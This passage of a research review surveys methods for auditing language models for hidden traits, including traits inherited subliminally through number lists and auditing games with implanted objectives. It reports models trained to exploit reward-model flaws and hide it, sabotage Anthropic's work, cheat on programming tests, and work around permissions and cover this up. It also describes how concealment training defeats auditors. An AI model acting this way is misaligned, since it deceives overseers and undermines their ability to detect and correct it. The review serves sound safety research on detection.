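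Morgulis and Hewitt note that their method assumes the teacher was steered with one fixed vector over a continuous range of layers, which is a strong assumption for an audit. The failure with prompted teachers is still somewhat puzzling, because Blank and colleagues could reproduce much of a prompt's effect with a single vector. Perhaps the vector that causes the preference isn't the one that best predicts the lists. A prompt can change number lists in many ways, and training will produce whichever vector reduces the error most, even if it has nothing to do with cats.

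### Searching for the teacher's prompt

For prompted teachers, it makes more sense to search for a prompt. Hu and colleagues do this with SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the method that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The reason that no other system prompt should explain the data better than the teacher's own is that the base model's expected error, when it has a system prompt s, is

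error(s) = entropy of the teacher's outputs + KL(teacher's outputs, base model's outputs with prompt s)

The first term is the unavoidable randomness in the lists. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, so in practice the teacher's prompt is only very likely to be among the best prompts.

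There are too many possible prompts to try them all, and improving a prompt word by word works badly. SALVE therefore starts with a soft prompt, 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's tokens and don't have to correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors to reduce the error on the lists while the model stays frozen.

Next, Hu and colleagues use the same model to translate the soft prompt into English. With the soft prompt in place, they ask the model to reply with only its system prompt. The answer is often generic, so they build the text one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four partial prompts. The program measures how well each of the 64 resulting prompts predicts 256 of the lists, then keeps the best four for the next round. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the best text found in any round.

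On the cat data, one recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Across the four animals, the average error was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's prompts. SALVE's prompts therefore reduced the error by about three quarters as much as the teacher's prompt did.

A low error doesn't guarantee a readable answer. Another method, which searched directly for tokens, reached an error of 0.452, but its prompts were gibberish and never included the animal's name. Having the model describe the soft prompt seems to be the crucial step. LARGO, an earlier method that also does this, produced the animal's name in 17 of 20 attempts, so SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search added little here.

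SALVE needs the data, the base model's weights and enough computing power to train the soft prompt. It doesn't need a student, a control student or a list of suspected traits. Hu and colleagues also recovered traits from subliminal data mixed with unrelated data. SALVE is weak on data from steered teachers, and vector recovery has the opposite weakness.

The method has also worked on traits that matter more than a favorite animal. Hu and colleagues took 740,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset that marks one answer in each pair as better. They kept the 25,000 pairs where a prompt to be sycophantic, or to be evil, most increased a small model's preference for the answer marked as better. Training on these pairs made students more sycophantic or misaligned, including students built on unrelated models.

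An AI auditor then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt from which the auditor often guessed the trait. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data began with an instruction to imagine being "a malevolent AI". Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs were almost always generic, and the auditor's success rate on them was near zero. Few of the other methods have had this kind of useful check for false alarms.

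However, the recovered prompts sometimes include invented instructions. One from the sycophancy data told the model to say only nice things about people and to be judgemental about carbohydrates. An auditor who didn't know the trait could easily mistake the second instruction for part of it.

### A trait in the data that the student doesn't learn

SALVE's success on data that hardly changed the student would be a false alarm for an auditor asking what that student had learned, but it could still be a useful warning about the data.

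Hu and colleagues found that how strongly a student acquires a preference can depend on how it is trained. In one experiment, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. In another, they trained only the table of vectors that represents the input tokens. Either change made Llama 3 students acquire preferences that they had barely shown after standard training. A dataset that seems safe because one student didn't change could therefore still affect a student trained differently.

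### Predicting what training will do

Other methods try to predict a student's behaviour directly. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the base model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each. They then add this average to the base model's activations at every layer while it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", and use its answers to predict the student's answers. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets from which people and language models had removed any visible reference to the target.

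| Target | Base model | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The prediction for Reagan is right about the direction of the effect but not its size, and the one for New York is completely wrong. Training on normal data also cut New York to 0.8 per cent of answers. So the biased data probably did favour New York a little, but the effect is visible only in comparison with a control student.

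There are two reasons to doubt that the method detects a hidden signal. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and used the best result as the prediction, which an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't do as reliably. For Reagan, an average over four examples also predicted about as much as an average over 256, which would be surprising if the method depended on a faint pattern spread across thousands of examples.

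In one of their safety tests, adding the average raised the share of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 47.25 per cent, but subtracting it at the same strength raised it to 48 per cent. In that test, at least, the increase seems to come from disturbing the model and not from anything specific to the data. Hadley and Gultepe ran a stricter test, in which they first subtracted the average for control lists, and found nothing.

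An auditor can run a similar screen with persona vectors by projecting the base model's activations on the training data onto a vector for a trait such as "evil" and looking for examples with high scores. This could work well for text that visibly expresses the trait. It is less likely to work for number lists, because it relies on average activations, and Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in activations of that kind.

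### Scoring lists by their probability

The score by which Liu and colleagues sorted number lists avoids activations altogether:

G = log P(list with the biased prompt) − average log P(list with neutral prompts)

In the worked example above, this gap was 0.34 for one list and a single neutral prompt. For lists that the biased teacher wrote, the average gap can't be negative, because it equals the KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with the biased prompt and with the neutral ones.

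Individual lists are nevertheless nearly useless as evidence. Suppose the average gap is 0.01. When two sets of probabilities are this similar, the gaps of individual lists have a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.01), or 0.14, so almost half of the teacher's lists have a negative gap. The average over 100 lists is still uncertain by 0.014, which is more than the gap. Over 10,000 lists the uncertainty falls to 0.0014, about a seventh of the gap. An auditor can therefore judge a whole dataset with confidence but can't identify which lists are responsible for the trait.

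The drift that higher-scoring lists cause can also show in a student's answers. Liu and colleagues sorted lists by score into six groups of 10,000. Qwen students trained on the highest-scoring group showed a much stronger owl preference than those trained on the lower groups. Among Llama students, only those trained on the top group showed any advantage. Removing the highest-scoring lists might therefore weaken the transfer, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

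A high score can be a false alarm when the teacher and student have different base models. Liu and colleagues used each student's base model to score 40,000 lists from an owl teacher built on a different model, then trained the student on the top 10,000. In five of six such pairings, the chosen lists scored higher on average than the lists used when teacher and student shared a base model. Yet these students named owls in at most 2.1 per cent of answers, compared with 6.8 to 29.3 per cent for students that shared their teacher's base model. Early training steps sometimes moved a student towards owls, but this did not last. An auditor who doesn't know where the data came from can't infer the size of the effect from the score alone.

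### Which methods need a suspected trait

Liu and colleagues' score requires a prompt that describes the trait, so an auditor can use it only to check for a trait they already suspect. Wang and colleagues' method requires slightly less prior knowledge. An auditor has to think of asking about animals but could then look for any animal that becomes more common in the answers.

| Method | Does the auditor need a suspected trait? | Which teachers' data has it worked on? |
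|---|---|---|
| Counting entangled numbers (Zur and colleagues) | Yes, a list of candidates | Prompted, for most animals |
| Average gradient (Hadley and Gultepe) | Yes, to have a vector for comparison | Steered, clearly only in Gemma |
| Vector recovery (Morgulis and Hewitt) | No | Steered |
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | No | Prompted; steered less reliably |
| Added average activation (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, at least the kind of question to ask | Mixed results on filtered data |
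| Probability gap (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, a prompt describing it | Prompted |

Vector recovery and SALVE have opposite strengths, so an auditor with no suspicions could run both on the same data. Neither is well suited to a teacher that got its trait from ordinary training, because such a teacher has no trait prompt or single steering vector to recover. This is probably the most common case, since developers often generate data with a model whose dispositions come from its own training.

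When the planned training run is small, the auditor can also train a trial student. In Wang and colleagues' panda experiment, LoRA training took 42 minutes on one GPU, and the prediction took about seven and a half minutes. The time saved would matter for a large model, but a small trial student gives the actual result of one training run, and the auditor can examine its weights and activations as well as its answers.

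## What have audits of models with hidden objectives shown?

A real auditor would combine several methods and follow up on anything odd. Researchers test such investigations with auditing games, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and challenge investigators to find it without being told what it is. The investigators have often succeeded, but in nearly every game the training data described or demonstrated the behaviour, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well auditors would do on student models trained on lists of numbers.

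### A model trained to exploit its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, proposed auditing games as a way to test audits and ran one with four teams of researchers. The hidden objective in their model was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model wrongly favours answers that recommend a film, the chatbot can learn to recommend films whether or not anyone wants them.

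According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues instilled this objective by first training the model on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then fine-tuned it on answers written under a system prompt, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. The objective itself required secrecy, because one of the supposed biases was an extremely low score for any answer admitting that flaws in training had affected the model.

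The replication used a simpler version of this training on Llama 3.3 70B. The new model also exploited five biases that its training data described but that it had never been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours.

Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a company blog post, reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, and all discovered the documents about reward-model biases.

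### What each tool contributed

Data search is the least likely of these tools to work on a subliminal student. The synthetic documents stated the objective in plain English, so an auditor could learn it by finding the right ones. When a student picks up a preference for owls from lists of numbers, no search term would lead an auditor from those lists to owls.

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few features from a large dictionary, without access to the training data. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor can then run the model on an ordinary question and investigate any active feature unrelated to the question. In the original game, however, the autoencoder was trained on the synthetic documents, so its dictionary could include features for the hidden objective's subject matter.

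For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder that was not trained on those documents. They added up each feature's activation at the marker that opens the model's reply and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by citing a country's population in brackets or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama it was active mainly on chemistry and technology, with some machine learning, so its usual label would hardly have suggested reward models. The researchers did not run an auditing game with this autoencoder and do not know whether it would have helped a team.

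Marks and colleagues also used unusual prompts to get the model to reveal information about the biases. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about them. When it continued a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4 per cent did. In the replication, further training in concealment cut both rates to nearly zero. Subliminal students usually have no training in concealment, so the auditor's difficulty is knowing what to ask.

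Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. At least one of four independent single-agent attempts would find the objective about as often (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), but the auditor would have to recognise which answer was right.

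Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so their success rates may overestimate how often they would succeed even on similar models.

### AuditBench

One model is a poor basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others depend on context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

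The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, which had supposedly shown the behaviour in evaluations. During the audit, a system prompt identified every model as PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning gave them examples of answers that revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised confessions and produced better concealment. The researchers trained in each of 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each way with both kinds of concealment training, which produced the 56 models.

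The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them captured the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

Three of the tools need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's message. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format. Each also has a scaffolded version, where a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. The agent can also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations.

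| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The success of the best tool, scaffolded text completion, depended heavily on the form of the training data. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can reproduce similar text when it continues a raw passage, but a subliminal student that reproduced its training data would write lists of numbers.

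The white-box tools, which read or change activations, were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering vector. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. After KTO, the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

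White-box tools helped a lot with some behaviours. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. If a feature for cats activated in a subliminal student on an unrelated question, it could provide a similar lead.

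None of these white-box tools compared the model with the original Llama, so AuditBench provides little information about activation diffing. That method has more evidence behind it on subliminal students than any tool AuditBench tested.

### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They could measure this gap because they also gave a language model the right answer and had it judge whether individual tool outputs pointed towards that answer.

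One reason for the gap was that agents made little use of their tools. Agents never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models. Agents with prefilling often began the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

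Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely confess to misalignment, and the agent spent its effort on these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. They found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

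Agents sometimes saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. Agents saw autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Such a clue is much easier to recognise when one already knows what the model does.

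An auditor reading a subliminal student's activations would face the same problem with weaker clues. Amjith and colleagues ranked words using single students' activation differences, and the trait usually ranked too low for an auditor to notice without already suspecting it.

The original model's habits also complicate the scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them, so an agent could identify a real problem in Llama and still fail because the problem wasn't implanted. With ten guesses, an agent could also name a common implanted fault, such as flattery, by luck. Since every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour, the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model without any. When looking for inherited preferences, an auditor without the base model could also mistake one of its original habits for an inherited trait.

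### Secrets that the training data never states

In most auditing games, the behaviour appears explicitly in the training data. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to subliminal learning because it studies two models whose training data never states the secret. One learned from 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that never appears. The other learned from 500 questions with answers suited to a user of one gender. Both models also learned not to reveal the secret.

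These models had to infer the secret word from many examples, as a subliminal student does. But a person reading the data could infer it too, and the researchers checked that the hints were enough to identify the word.

A third model learned to follow an instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The instruction was written in Base64, a simple text encoding. In each case, a smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the word, the instruction or the user's gender.

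Simple methods again worked best. When the auditor began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or made the model write the user's next message, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. When the researchers took the same information from the original models instead, the benefit disappeared, except for a small one on the encoded instruction, which Llama could already partly decode.

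White-box tools did worse when the auditor asked directly for the secret. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Reading activations works better while the model is doing a task that depends on the hidden knowledge. It is difficult to choose such a task for a trait nobody suspects, unless the trait also shifts activations on unrelated text.

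One method sometimes misled the auditor by returning words for both genders. These words indicated that gender was the subject, but not which gender the model assumed. Similarly, the image probe of Amjith and colleagues detected a topic but not the attitude toward it.

An earlier version of the experiment made white-box tools look better than they were. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. They added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data for the final version. They still warn that a secret acquired gradually over several stages of training might be harder to find.

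### The same quirk, trained in different ways

How models are trained can affect an audit's results even when the models behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to treat false claims about baking as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods on two small open-weight models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Within each group of models sharing a quirk, they adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often when the subject came up. The strength of the quirk therefore doesn't fully explain why a tool found it more easily in some models than in others.

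The tests covered activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and a related method. Results varied widely between training methods, and a training method that made one quirk easy to find often did not make another easy to find. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, at least for the baking facts.

When Szablewski and colleagues replaced existing text about the military with newly generated examples, the models mentioned submarines as often as before but were harder to interpret. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that such mixing reliably weakens the trace.

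Most new models learn from a broad mixture of data, not a separate dataset about one quirk. To imitate this, the researchers worked the quirk into OLMo's original direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret.

The trained models then served as teachers for 96 student models. Using activation oracles, investigators identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases on average for the directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent for the students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6 per cent, for students whose teachers were trained with DPO.

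Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the original training data leaves a trace that makes a quirk easier to find. A student trains only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it learns the quirk without that style. If this is right, subliminal students should also be harder to audit than the usual test models, because they too learn only from a teacher's outputs.

But the students' training data openly showed the quirk, and the researchers gave teachers and students different base models to prevent subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found that students that share a base model with their teacher can acquire a consistent shift along the direction of the teacher's prompt. This shift might make the trait easier to find. The experiment therefore shows that learning from a teacher can make a trait harder to find, but it doesn't show what happens when the teacher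 passes on the trait through meaningless data.

Where activation oracles and the logit lens detected anything, they generally did better with the differences between the trained and original models' activations than with the trained model's activations alone. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

### Behaviour that nobody implanted

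The tools may also look effective because implanted behaviours are unusually easy to spot. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that arises naturally in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their system runs a model on real user requests, looks for surprising answers, and edits those requests to find out what caused the answers.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 answers. The mistake came from the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

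Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe an activation in words). None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies and after considerable effort to find better prompts and settings.

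The tools improved some of the agent's answers and worsened others, with no net effect. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the request and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Auditors can often find a model's implanted quirk by looking for a concept that is active although nothing in the conversation mentions it. This works for a secret word, but not for the names "max" and "min", because they are already in the request.

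An inherited preference for cats resembles the secret word more than the misleading names, because an auditor could notice if a student's activations shifted towards cats on text about the weather. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence against finding traits of this kind. It is more discouraging for inherited sycophancy or backdoors, where the auditor has to learn which feature of a request triggers the behaviour. The test also excluded steering and activation patching, because intervening on the model is close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

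Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers explain odd behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditor of a subliminal student may have no odd behaviour to describe, so a tool that suggests where to look could be more useful in that case, if its suggestions are right.

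### Audits of production models

AI companies have begun to use these methods on models they release. The white-box section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training, which is the closest published use of activation diffing on a production model. The comparison tracked the growth of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic also suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness and examined the effect on its behaviour in test scenarios.

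Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. It analyses internal representations behind destructive actions and a case in which the model worked around its permissions and covered this up. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside author's summary of this work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

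In these audits, researchers typically find a worrying transcript first and then identify the features active in it, according to a June 2026 update by Der, Kamath and Thompson on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. This can explain misbehaviour that someone has noticed, but if no test has brought out an inherited trait, researchers would have no transcript to start from.

The results are also hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic applies interpretability tools to questions with no known answer, such as whether the model privately suspects it is being tested. Anthropic hedges most of these findings accordingly. The system cards show that companies consider the tools useful, but not how often the tools miss something.

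Anthropic tested its behavioural audit on five models that it already knew to be saboteurs or harmless (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal company knowledge, trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work, and kept two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly without looking at any activations.

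The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the average scores and overall summaries did not show it. The harmless models also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5 does, which made the saboteurs stand out less. The saboteurs would have been easy to identify in a comparison with the released model, but the harmless models would have looked suspicious too. An auditor of a subliminal student needs control students for the same reason.

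This game may also include a trace of subliminal learning. The same internal Claude model generated the saboteurs' training data, under a system prompt that told it to sabotage Anthropic and never to discuss this outside its private reasoning. The researchers then removed the prompt and the reasoning from the data. When later asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," one student wrote, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors."

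Treutlein and colleagues say the student may have acquired the goal through subliminal learning, since it shared a base model with the teacher. But some of the training examples contained visible sabotage, so the student could have inferred the goal from them. Training a different base model on the same transcripts would help separate the two explanations. If only students that shared the teacher's base model stated the goal, the visible examples alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

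### Would the same tools find an inherited trait?

The table sets out where a person could have found each hidden behaviour in the training data.

| Study | What the data contained | Could a reader find the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Documents about the biases, and answers that exploited them | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench) | Documents describing the behaviour, or conversations demonstrating it | Yes |
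| Cywiński and colleagues, word and gender | Hints at the word, or answers suited to one gender | Yes, by inference |
| Cywiński and colleagues, encoded instruction | Coded instructions and answers that followed them | Yes, though each new secret arrives in the prompt |
| Szablewski and colleagues, students | A teacher's answers, including some that showed the quirk | Yes |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Work transcripts with subtle or obvious sabotage | Yes, in some of them |
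| Karvonen and colleagues | The ordinary training data of public models | No one implanted a behaviour |

These results may apply to subliminal students because an auditor examines the finished model, not its history. A love of cats might change activations in much the same way whether the model learned it from essays about cats or from numbers. There is some evidence for this. The Activation Difference Lens worked on both a subliminal student and models trained on readable text, and the direction that Blank and colleagues found in students resembles the effect of an explicit instruction to love cats.

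Szablewski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against assuming this. Their models showed the same quirk about equally often, but how easy it was to find depended heavily on the training method and data. Changing from text to numbers could make even more difference than changing between two sets of ordinary text did.

Whether these results carry over to traits inherited from innocuous data probably depends on the tool. Data search and raw text completion succeed largely by recovering what the model read, and number lists contain nothing useful to recover. A tool that detects a constant shift in activations doesn't depend on readable data, so its successes are more likely to carry over. Failures may carry over more readily than successes. An agent that misses a behaviour demonstrated in thousands of conversations, as AuditBench's agent often did after KTO, is unlikely to do better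 when the model learned the same behaviour from numbers and shows it just as rarely.

Researchers could test this with the matching procedure of Szablewski and colleagues. They would train one student model on text that openly expresses a love of cats and another on number lists generated by a teacher model that loves cats, starting both students from the teacher's base model. They would adjust the training until both students named cats equally often, then give each student to investigators who knew neither the trait nor the kind of data. Any difference in the investigators' success would measure how much the audits of the past two years have depended on training data that revealed the behaviour.
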